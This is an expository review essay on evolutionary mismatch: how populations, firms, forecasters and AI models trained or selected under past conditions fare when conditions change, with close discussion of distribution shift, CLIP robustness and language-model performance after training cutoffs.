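Some populations evolved toward a fixed goal, such as an output that is on if exactly one of the first two inputs or exactly one of the last two is on. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations. Each change replaced one part of the goal. For example, a test of whether two inputs differed became a test of whether they matched.

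After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often switch to a familiar goal within one generation, with only one or two mutations. Populations with a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to the same change. The circuits that evolved under changing goals had separate modules for different parts of the task, so a mutation could alter one part without damaging the others.

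The researchers then had the two groups compete on goals that neither had faced before. Populations with a varied past won about 75% of the contests when the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, and about 70% when one part was entirely new. When the goal was random, each side won half the time. In a second set of simulations, of RNA folding, a varied past helped with new combinations but gave no clear advantage when a part was new.

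The populations with a varied past owed their advantage to the way each circuit was built rather than to a larger stock of variants, since they were less genetically diverse than the others. Their flexible circuits used more components than a single goal required. When the goal stopped changing and selection even slightly favored smaller circuits, the flexibility declined within a few tens of generations. The algae kept their plasticity in constant water for far longer, so how fast flexibility declines in a stable period probably depends on how much it reduces fitness.

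Variety alone may not be enough. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated networks of genes that controlled the development of an insect-like body. They defined eight possible body patterns built from the same modules, such as wings and antennae, and selected for only three of them in turn. They then tested whether the evolved networks could also produce the other five.

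When the target changed every two generations, the networks settled on a compromise that matched none of the three patterns. When it changed extremely slowly, they kept only the first one or two. At intermediate speeds they produced all three, and occasionally three of the unseen patterns, but they did not produce all eight at any speed. As selection continued, the networks matched past targets more closely but the full set less well, which machine learning researchers call overfitting.

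Random noise in the targets delayed the overfitting. A small penalty for every connection between genes worked much better, and produced networks that could generate all eight patterns. It removed links between modules that had merely happened to occur together in the three examples. Too large a penalty prevented the networks from learning anything useful. The success also depended on the researchers' choice of targets, because a preference for few connections suits modules that really are independent, as these were. In both sets of simulations, a varied past helped only with new conditions that shared its structure.

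### What learners inherit

An animal can learn a response that none of its ancestors had, but it inherits its way of learning. Rats easily associate a taste with later sickness, but not a light or a sound. In nature, food is much more likely than a sound to cause sickness, so the bias usually saves time. If a sound warned of poison, the same bias would slow the rat's learning. *Origins of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which Dunlap and Stephens made either color or odor the reliable sign of a bad taste for dozens of generations of fruit flies. The results supported the idea that animals learn more easily from cues that were reliable for their ancestors.

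Learners also inherit what counts as a reward. A person who finds the best bakery in a new city has learned successfully, judged by taste, even if the result is bad for their health. More experience makes them better at finding pastries but doesn't by itself change what tastes good to them.

The speed of learning is a further inherited assumption. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* describes how quickly animals learn, and how long they remember, as adjustments to different ecological conditions. In a common model of learning, an animal revises its estimate of how good an option is after each try:

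new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (result − old estimate).

If *a* is 0.1, about half of an outdated belief remains after seven tries. If *a* is 0.5, half of it is gone after one try, but a single fluke also moves the estimate halfway to the wrong value. The best setting for *a* depends on how often conditions changed in the past and how noisy the results were.

Individual learning doesn't help if the results arrive too late for the learner to connect them with their cause, as when a diet leads to diabetes decades later. People could learn of the danger from others, but only if the diet has been around long enough for someone to have seen its effects.

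## Successful firms and forecasters in unfamiliar conditions

Firms also learn from their results, but they often can't tell which habits produced those results. A bakery that has lasted 40 years may owe its success to its recipes, prices, location or luck, and the owner may credit the wrong one. Competition can preserve a useful habit even when owners don't recognize its value, because bakeries without the habit tend to close. As a result, the owner may not know which conditions the bakery's success depends on until one of them changes.

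### How markets select what nobody understands

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, disputed the assumption in economics textbooks of the time that firms choose whatever action earns the most profit. He argued that every action has a range of possible results, so no manager can know in advance which one will earn the most. Profitable firms survive in the market whatever the reasoning behind their decisions.

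Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on random roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them wise, though they were lucky. If the gasoline supply then moves to another road, the travelers stranded there start moving again. The traffic as a whole has adapted without anyone changing course. As in evolutionary rescue from existing variation, this works only if the useful variant still exists. A failed firm, unlike a stranded traveler, has usually gone by the time conditions turn in its favor.

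Long survival is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's survival for a century therefore proves little about its managers' skill unless we know how many similar firms started at the same time. Surviving firms also only need to be better than their actual rivals, which may all be bad at making decisions.

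Alchian thought that many business conventions, such as standard markups, began as imitations of successful firms. Managers can also experiment, but they learn from a trial only if they can compare its result with the result of another action. If conditions change between trials, managers can't tell whether the new action or the new conditions changed the result.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this view in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which compares a firm's routines to genes. A routine lasts because staff keep performing it. Much of the knowledge it requires is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to explain it, and each employee may know only one part. A routine can spread as a firm grows even if nobody remembers its purpose.

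*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes a carmaker in the 1970s whose engineers used their traditional methods to design a hood in a new, lighter steel. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers realized that their methods worked well for ordinary steel but that nobody quite knew why. Their past success had depended on some property of ordinary steel that they had never needed to identify.

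The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection also makes firms hard to change. Hannan doubted the common assumption that organizations adapt easily, because so many fail. According to a profile by Stanford GSB (2002), he explained that people value organizations for being reliable and accountable. Predictable routines and structures provide both qualities, but they also produce inertia. A firm that reorganizes becomes less reliable for a while and may fail before it recovers.

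Selection can produce a rigid population even if no firm becomes more rigid with age. Suppose half of a group of new firms are rigid and half are flexible, and that 2% of the rigid firms and 4% of the flexible ones fail each year. After 50 years, nearly three quarters of the survivors are rigid. Rigid firms do better while conditions stay the same, but when conditions change, few flexible ones are left. New firms also take time to replace old ones, so markets have their own adaptation lag. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, points out that the mix of firms at any moment may not be the one that present conditions favor.

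### Computer makers that entered a new market

If competition fits firms closely to one market, the survivors should do well there and badly elsewhere. Barnett and Pontikes (2008) tested this on the US computer industry in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*. Lewis Carroll's Red Queen has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for contests in which each side's improvement forces the other to improve, and Barnett and Pontikes expected competing firms to affect each other in the same way.

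The data cover 2,602 manufacturers of mainframe, midrange and microcomputers up to 1994. The industry grew from 131 firms in 1975 to 749 in 1990, then shrank to 412 by 1994. Midrange computers were already established when microcomputers appeared in the mid-1970s. Of the 841 firms that made midrange computers, 258 also made microcomputers at some point.

The researchers measured a firm's history of competition in competitor-years. A firm that faced 100 rivals in each of five years has 500 of them. They also counted how many different rivals the firm had faced, because adapting to each new one may be costly. In their model, the firm's current failure rate is

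baseline rate × exp(*aK* + *bT*),

where *K* is the number of different rivals so far and *T* is the number of competitor-years. The baseline takes account of other influences such as the firm's size, its time in the market, interest rates and the current number of competitors. Barnett and Pontikes expected *b* to be negative, because competition strengthens the firms that survive it, and *a* to be positive.

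With invented values of 0.004 for *a* and −0.002 for *b*, a firm that faced the same 100 rivals for five years would have a failure rate 55% of the baseline. If ten new rivals had replaced ten old ones each year, the firm would have met 140 rivals in total, and its failure rate would be 64% of the baseline. Five years of competition lower the failure rate in both cases, but more so when the rivals stay the same.

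To study the move into microcomputers, the researchers added a term for competitor-years in the midrange market. They expected this history to raise the failure rate in the new market. If each competitor-year added 0.001 to the exponent, again an invented value, 500 of them would raise the failure rate by 65%.

The researchers also expected the firms with the most to lose from entering another market to be especially keen to enter. Managers whose firm has beaten many rivals may conclude that it can succeed at anything, though its record is evidence only about the market it competed in. Recent victories should encourage them most, so the researchers gave less weight to older competition. A year of competition counted fully one year later and half as much after four years. Of the 500 competitor-years in the example, about 323 would count as recent and the rest as distant.

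The estimates supported this account. Firms that had survived more competition were less likely to fail in their home market. Midrange makers with such a history were more likely to enter the microcomputer market, and more likely to fail after entering. This closely fits the definition of evolutionary mismatch, because the same history lowered the risk of failure in one market and raised it in another. The result also extends Hannan and Freeman's argument, since managers who don't notice their firm's inertia may attempt changes that the firm can't carry out.

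In the market-entry data, however, recent competition had a correlation of 0.89 with distant competition and 0.96 with the number of different rivals, which makes their effects hard to separate. Firms also chose whether to enter, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the model did not account for.

Barnett and Pontikes also define failure broadly. They counted a firm as leaving the market if a much larger company bought it, though its owners may have welcomed the sale. They also counted a maker of midrange computers that tried microcomputers and dropped them, even if it went back to a profitable business. Of all exits from a market, 93% were exits from the whole industry, but that is mainly because most firms had only ever been in one market.

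### Why leaders in photolithography kept losing

The computer study can't show what went wrong inside the firms. Henderson and Clark studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, more closely. They collected data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Four times, a different firm became the market leader when a new generation of machines arrived, even though the established firm had usually invested heavily in it. The table gives shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986.

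| Established firm | Share of its own generation | Share of the next generation | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasper | 17% (contact aligners) | 8% (proximity aligners) | Canon, 67% |
| Canon | 67% (proximity aligners) | 21% (scanners) | Perkin-Elmer, 78% |
| Perkin-Elmer | 78% (scanners) | 10% (first steppers) | GCA, 55% |
| GCA | 55% (first steppers) | 12% (second steppers) | Nikon, 70% |

After these changes, the machines still shone light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, and much of the firms' scientific and technical knowledge still applied. The main change was in how the parts affected one another. Henderson and Clark call this architectural innovation, and distinguish knowledge of components from knowledge of how they fit together. Once an industry settles on a standard design, engineers keep improving the components but stop thinking about the connections. Knowledge of the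 connections remains in the firm's habits, such as who talks to whom, which information people ignore and which solutions they try first.

Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In these machines the mask touched the wafer, which could damage both. A proximity aligner avoids this by holding the mask slightly above the wafer, so its performance depends on keeping the gap exactly even. Kasper's contact aligners already had a mechanism that separated the mask and wafer, but only during positioning, when its precision hardly mattered. Kasper modified the mechanism slightly and sold the result as a proximity aligner. It worked poorly, and customers rarely used it in proximity mode.

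When customers complained about misaligned patterns, Kasper blamed the customers' wafer processing, because processing errors had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. The same complaints now had a different cause. Kasper's engineers also examined Canon's much better machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They judged it by criteria developed for contact aligners, under which Canon's redesigned gap mechanism seemed unimportant. GCA later made the same mistake about Nikon's stepper.

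Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly predicted how the individual components of scanners and steppers would improve, but they did not foresee how those improvements would combine to give steppers a decisive advantage.

These histories show how success can mislead a firm, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study. Kasper also had trouble with high-volume manufacturing and changed its top management several times in quick succession. Bad luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the pattern repeated across four generations.

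### Radio makers that succeeded in television

Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, found that experience in an old market can be a great advantage in a new one. They collected data on every US radio manufacturer and on the survival and innovation of every company that entered television manufacturing. The few large firms that came to dominate the television industry had previously made radios, and experience with radios was the main influence on a new television maker's capability.

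The more experienced radio makers were also more likely to enter the television market, just as midrange computer makers with long competitive histories were more likely to enter microcomputers. Barnett and Pontikes attribute the computer makers' eagerness to a bias, but the radio makers evidently had good reason to be eager. A high rate of entry among successful firms is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence unless the entrants later do badly.

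The most likely reason for the different outcomes is that making televisions posed much the same organizational problems as making radios. Both were electronic receivers for the home, so a radio maker could keep many of its routines. Midrange and microcomputer makers seem to have run quite different businesses. In the years Barnett and Pontikes studied, midrange computer shipments peaked at about 250,000 a year, while microcomputer shipments reached 15.7 million. Routines that suited a few large sales may well have been wrong for a mass market.

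The two studies also measured different kinds of experience, production experience and competitor-years. A company that made radios for many years in a market with few competitors would have plenty of the first but little of the second. Making a product may teach skills that transfer widely, while competing with particular rivals adapts a firm to those rivals. If so, both findings could hold within a single industry.

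Barnett and Pontikes acknowledge that their theory has no criterion for how different two markets must be before experience becomes harmful, and it is easy to label markets similar or different afterwards. Similar technology does not reliably predict whether experience will help. RCA, a radio maker, succeeded in television but did badly with portable transistor radios, which should have been closer to its original business. Its engineers had built a prototype in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony used the transistor radio to enter the American market, and for years made its radios with technology licensed from RCA.

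A better predictor would be whether the relationships a firm's routines depend on still hold, such as those between the parts of a machine or between a maker and its customers. This predictor fits all these cases, but researchers worked it out after they knew the results. To test it properly, they would have to record the relationships before firms enter a new market and predict which ones will no longer hold.

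### Forecasters chosen for their records

Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions settled within a year or so. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 of them and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions turned out.

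AI advanced much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities they gave to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened, and to AI scoring at least as high as it did on three tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
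| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This looks like mismatch. On most political questions, things stay the same or change slowly, so a tournament rewards people who doubt predictions of rapid change. That habit would make them underestimate a technology that was improving unusually fast.

The four outcomes are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they are related. A general advance in language models would raise all the scores together. If the outcomes were independent, all four results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But if success at the olympiad guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be the chance of the olympiad result, which the experts put at only 3.7 times the superforecasters' figure.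 The right ratio is probably between 3.7 and 65, and closer to what one surprise would give than to what four independent ones would.

The experts, who had not been chosen for their forecasting records, were also badly wrong. The Brier score measures error as the squared difference between a forecast and the result, so 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On these four outcomes, the average probabilities in the table give the superforecasters about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58. Selection for past accuracy might explain the difference between the groups, but not why both did worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

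Superforecasters' doubts about rapid change helped them on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured from the air, experts more so. Across all the questions settled so far, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters' caution may help where change is slow and hurt where it is fast, which would limit the mismatch to one kind of question. The results fit equally well with experts being more optimistic about technology in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

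The tournament also shows how far the conditions that superforecasters were selected under still hold. Individual superforecasters and experts clearly beat educated members of the public, but not two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so a record built on them may be a poor guide to how someone will handle a sudden change. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy over individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, more than choosing between superforecasters and experts did.

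More recent results suggest that a good record still has value on ordinary questions. From mid-2024 to mid-2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus held four quarterly contests between teams of its top human forecasters and teams of the best AI systems, and the humans won each time. In May 2026, the humans still led individual AI models on its leaderboard. An AI system finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the platform's Spring 2026 Cup, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Using a simple extrapolation, Metaculus projected that AI models would overtake its top forecasters around June 2027.

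Metaculus also found that selection can go wrong before conditions change. It tuned the instructions for one AI model until the model's forecasts came closer to those of the human crowd. In a live tournament in late 2025, the tuned version averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original, possibly because agreement with the crowd was the wrong measure to select for.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the 2022 participants who were most accurate on the settled questions differed from the others in their views about existential risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so choosing forecasters by their short-range accuracy would not have favored the more worried or the less worried ones.

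## Whether broad pretraining makes AI models robust to new conditions

Superforecasters build their track records on a narrow range of questions, and most firms learn from one or two markets. Developers of large AI models try to avoid this narrowness by pretraining them on a huge and varied collection of text or images before adapting them to particular tasks. If the collection covers enough conditions, few of those the model later encounters should be new to it, though how well this works depends on what changes between training and use.

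### Three kinds of distribution shift

Suppose a clinic trains a model on its records to estimate whether a patient has flu (*y*) from the patient's age and symptoms (*x*). The data can then change in three ways.

| Kind of shift | Example | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | The clinic starts to see many more elderly patients | How often each kind of patient appears | The chance that a given kind of patient has flu |
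| Changed frequencies of outcomes (label shift) | A flu epidemic begins | How common flu is | How often flu causes each symptom |
| Changed relation between input and right answer (concept shift) | A new virus causes the same symptoms as flu | What the symptoms indicate | Possibly everything the model can observe |

Past data can help a great deal when inputs change. If elderly patients made up 2% of a clinic's old records and are now half of its patients, the clinic can count each of their records 25 times as heavily when training a model. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) reports that such reweighting has a mathematical guarantee, provided that the relation between input and right answer has not changed. The guarantee weakens as the old and new inputs become less alike. If the old records contain no elderly patients, there is nothing to reweight. A larger and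 more varied set of records makes such gaps less likely.

Changed frequencies are also manageable. Suppose 80% of flu patients have both fever and a cough, compared with 10% of other patients. When 5% of all patients have flu, someone with both symptoms has a 30% chance of having it. When an epidemic raises the share to 40%, the chance rises to 84%. The clinic can calculate the new chance from its old records and the new flu rate, without retraining the model.

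A model trained only on medical records from before a new virus appeared cannot distinguish that virus from flu in a patient whose symptoms fit both. The records are the same whichever illness the patient turns out to have, so the model gives the same answer either way and is wrong in one of the two cases. Adding more records from before the virus would not change this.

More information about the present would help. If the input included a laboratory test for the virus, the model could in principle tell the two cases apart. But a relation often changes because of something the model can't observe, just as people can't taste that a diet drink's sweetness comes without energy. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines this problem for variables that language models can't pick up from text. Developers who ignore such variables can be too optimistic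 about how well a model will do in a new setting, and the model may still fail after they have adjusted it for every visible difference.

### An upper limit on error in new conditions

The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues derived a limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from a source setting, *S*, to a target setting, *T*. It appears in *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) as

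error in *T* ≤ error in *S* + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + β.

The distance *d* measures how different the inputs in the two settings are for the kind of model in question. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that *d* compares how often two models disagree in each setting. Half of *d* is the largest difference in that rate between the two settings for any pair of models. The irreducible term, β, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of this kind could achieve.

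If a model has an error of 5% in its training setting, half the distance is 8 percentage points and β is 2%, its error in the new setting is at most 15%. If patients look exactly as before but the right answer has reversed for every one of them, the distance is zero, yet every model's errors in the two settings add up to 100%. β is therefore 100%, and a model that was perfect in the training setting can be wrong every time in the new one.

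The clinic can measure the source error from its own records and estimate the distance using new patients who have no diagnosis yet. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating β, the term that captures a changed relation, usually takes at least some correct answers from the new setting. The clinic therefore usually can't check β in advance.

Broad pretraining can reduce the source error and bring the training data closer to the conditions of use. A larger model may lower β, because it can learn separate rules for situations that look different. But larger models can also disagree with one another in more ways, which tends to increase *d*. The formula gives only an upper limit on error, and real models often do much better.

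### Effective robustness and CLIP

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between image models' accuracy on familiar pictures and their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The correlation held for many kinds of model, training set sizes and lengths of training, and for many kinds of shift, including shifts in satellite and wildlife photographs. It was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a set of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) adds that mislabeled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

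Where the correlation holds, researchers can fit a line that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds that prediction. Suppose models that score 70% on familiar photographs usually score 40% on shifted ones, and models that score 80% usually score 50%. A new model that scores 80% and 50% is 10 points more accurate on shifted photographs than the models that score 70% on familiar ones, but it has no effective robustness because 50% is what the line predicts.

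For years, almost every image model's accuracy under new conditions closely tracked its accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark, which contains over a million labeled pictures, mostly photographs. The best-known exception was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP learns to match pictures with text and classifies a picture by finding the label whose wording fits best, so it could classify ImageNet pictures without training on them. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under new conditions by up to 75%.

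The captions used to train CLIP were an obvious possible cause of its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this by training CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures, with captions for the CLIP models. At the same ImageNet accuracy, both kinds were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as the original CLIP. That left CLIP's much more varied training data as the most likely explanation.

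*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) mentions that effective robustness depends on which data count as familiar. When researchers used a different collection of images in place of ImageNet, no model stood out, including CLIP. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet was no more familiar to it than some of the "shifted" data.

### Diverse data or familiar test images

Several of the tests on which CLIP did well consist of sketches, paintings and cartoons of the objects in ImageNet. These are unfamiliar to a model trained only on photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the internet, which include many drawings. CLIP might have learned to recognize objects in any style, or it might simply have seen many similar drawings.

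Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP after removing the training images most similar to the test sketches. They deleted 8.3 million of about 200 million images, so that no remaining image was closer to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet. Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend among models trained on ImageNet, a model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on sketches. CLIP's effective robustness, the gap between its actual and predicted accuracy, was therefore still about 31 points.

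This seemed to favor diversity, but millions of drawings remained in the training data because the researchers had deleted only close matches to test images, such as a sketch of a dog much like one in the test. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole category, using a classifier they trained to separate photographs from what they called renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures. They then trained CLIP on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and on renditions.

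| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images, roughly 8–14% of them renditions | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no drawings or other renditions, CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Adding photographs did not solve the problem. Across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on the same number of random web images. The 2023 experiment had left at least 11 million renditions in the data, which probably explains much of CLIP's high score there. CLIP could do well without near copies of the test images, as long as its training data included many other renditions.

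The photographs still helped, because models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A fairly small amount of the right data can therefore improve accuracy a lot, if developers know which kind they will need.

These experiments separate coverage from extrapolation. A model succeeds by coverage when its training data include the kind of case it meets, even if the exact case is new, and by extrapolation when they don't. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much training on other styles helps a model recognize a missing one. CLIP models trained almost entirely on photographs identified 19.5% of test sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches from the test collection, raised accuracy to 30.1%. A model also trained on sketches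 of the same kinds of object reached 44.3%, so the other styles closed about 43% of the gap.

Accuracy on very simple doodles stayed poor even after training on all the other styles, probably because doodles share few visual features with them. Parter and colleagues' logic circuits likewise gained nothing from varied past goals when the new goal was random.

Partial coverage could be harmful. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some objects to the training data and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to associate the sketch style with the objects it had seen sketched. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, which supports that explanation.

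### The trade-off in choosing pretraining data

Recent theory makes the role of coverage more precise. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, studied models that predict a number from a few examples in their input. (A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.) They proved that a model's extra error on new tasks is at most

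4*R* × √[(χ² + 1) × *E*] + a term for how well even an ideal learner could do from the examples.

Here *R* is a limit on the size of the true values, *E* is how far the model falls short of the ideal learner on its pretraining tasks, and χ² measures how much the mix of tasks has changed. More pretraining and a larger model can make *E* as small as desired, so they can compensate for any finite shift.

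The guarantee weakens as the shift grows, though. Suppose one type of task makes up 1% of pretraining and all of later use. Then χ² + 1 is 1/0.01, or 100, and *E* has to be 100 times smaller to give the same limit as with no shift. If the type makes up 0.01% of pretraining, *E* has to be 10,000 times smaller. If it never occurs in pretraining, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

A developer might respond by including more unusual tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) shows that this has a drawback. The paper represents each task as a point, with ordinary tasks near the center and unusual ones far from it. In one example, the model has to predict the next value of a quantity that fluctuates but keeps returning to an average. The average and the speed of return define the task, and the model has to infer both from the values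 so far.

The analysis compares pretraining mixes with thin and heavy tails. Tasks far from the center are extremely rare in a thin-tailed mix, such as a bell curve, but only uncommon in a heavy-tailed one. Out of a million tasks drawn from a bell curve, fewer than one on average would lie more than five units from the center, compared with about 15,000 from a typical heavy-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom).

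Azizian and Hasan separate two sources of error. The model may fail to identify its task, or it may have learned too little from its training sample to do well on tasks it has not seen. Heavier tails in the pretraining distribution reduce the first error when the tasks in use differ from those in pretraining, because the model more readily treats a task as unusual. But they increase the second, because unusual tasks vary so widely that a limited sample represents them poorly, and a few extreme ones can distort what the model learns. More training data reduces this drawback.

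The trade-off resembles bet-hedging in desert plants. Azizian and Hasan tested their predictions on numerical tasks, so it is unclear how large the trade-off is for language models, whose developers often have far more data. The trade-off suggests that extreme variety can be a mistake in fields with little data.

### Better everywhere or better under change

A model can improve on data from new conditions without becoming less sensitive to the change in conditions. For example, in the radiology paper *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans from 125 datasets. They then trained the best model to outline particular structures, using labeled scans from one source, and tested it on scans from another source with different hospitals, scanners and patients. The Dice score measures how well the model's outline overlaps with the correct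 one, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Score on familiar data | Score on shifted data | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| Pretrained | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |

For a hospital choosing a model, the scores on shifted data matter most, and pretraining raised them by 4.5 points, a substantial gain. The share of its score that a model kept at a new hospital barely changed. If the pretrained model had kept 87.4%, like the other model, it would still have scored about 73.8 on shifted data. So about three quarters of the gain came from being better at the task in general, and about a quarter from losing less at the new hospital.

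A model can retain most of its score on shifted data and still score low. CURIA, an earlier pretrained model, retained 87.5% of its score, but it fell from only 71.7 on familiar data to 62.7 on shifted data. The averages come from seven pairs of datasets, so the small difference in retention may not be reliable. Harsy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the gains came from the number of scans, their variety or careful selection.

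### Larger language models

Language models show a similar pattern. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. They measured each one's loss, a measure of prediction error, on general text and on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two losses followed a curve of the form

test loss ≈ *K* × (text loss − *E*₁)^κ + *E*₂,

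where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset can reach. Changing the pretraining data moved models to a different curve. Changing their size had little or no effect on the curve, and neither did replacing the Transformer with a quite different architecture.

A larger model does better on the tests, but mostly by moving further along the same curve toward a floor, *E*₂, that depends on the data. The models studied were small by current standards, and the curve describes familiar kinds of test, so it may not hold for the largest models or for abilities that developers add after pretraining.

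Experiments that alter the input give mixed results. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) provides some of the better evidence that scale improves robustness. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and the study split the text in unusual ways. On a set of questions in several languages, a model with 4 billion parameters lost 14.7% of its original score of 47.6, and one with 14 billion lost 10.8% of its original 65.3. Both losses are about 7 points, so the larger model was more robust in percentage terms but about equally robust in points.

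*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) found that larger text embedding models, which represent the meaning of text, improved about equally on original and altered text, although they handled changes of language better. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in mathematics problems and found no correlation between a model's size and its robustness. But a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was more robust than its predecessor, so developers can improve robustness without relying on size, perhaps through changes in training. Changing the names and numbers lowered accuracy by about 4 to 5 points in Chinese and 12 to 14 in Twi, a language of Ghana with far less text online. Thinner coverage in the training data is a natural explanation for the larger drop in Twi.

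Even changes in wording that preserve the meaning can affect a language model's accuracy. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes an experiment that gave a language model the same network of connections in different written forms. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee also concludes that when language models seem to match specialized models on such data, it is often because the test was in their training data, they had extra information, or another program did the calculation.

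### Events and tasks after the training cutoff

Text written after a model's training cutoff is a natural test of extrapolation because the model can't have been trained on it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small language model on each year of web text from 2013 onward and tested each model on every other year. Models did worse the further the test year was from the training year, and the decline was steeper for later test years than for earlier ones. This is probably because each year's text still discusses earlier events but can't mention later ones.

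Larger models have the same problem to some degree. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that language models do worse on text from after their training period and that scale alone doesn't fix this. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes later experiments where newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future. This may be partly because they start from a higher level of performance.

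*Asking For An Old Friend* describes a test of eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed as new evidence appeared. The models often gave the outdated answer because most of the literature in their training data supported it. In such cases, training on more old data can make a model more likely to be wrong.

Not every test shows a decline in performance on material from after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions about scientific papers from a 26-month period, and eight leading models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs. A decline appeared when the researchers made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. They also had a language model reword coding problems on which earlier work had found a decline, and the decline disappeared.

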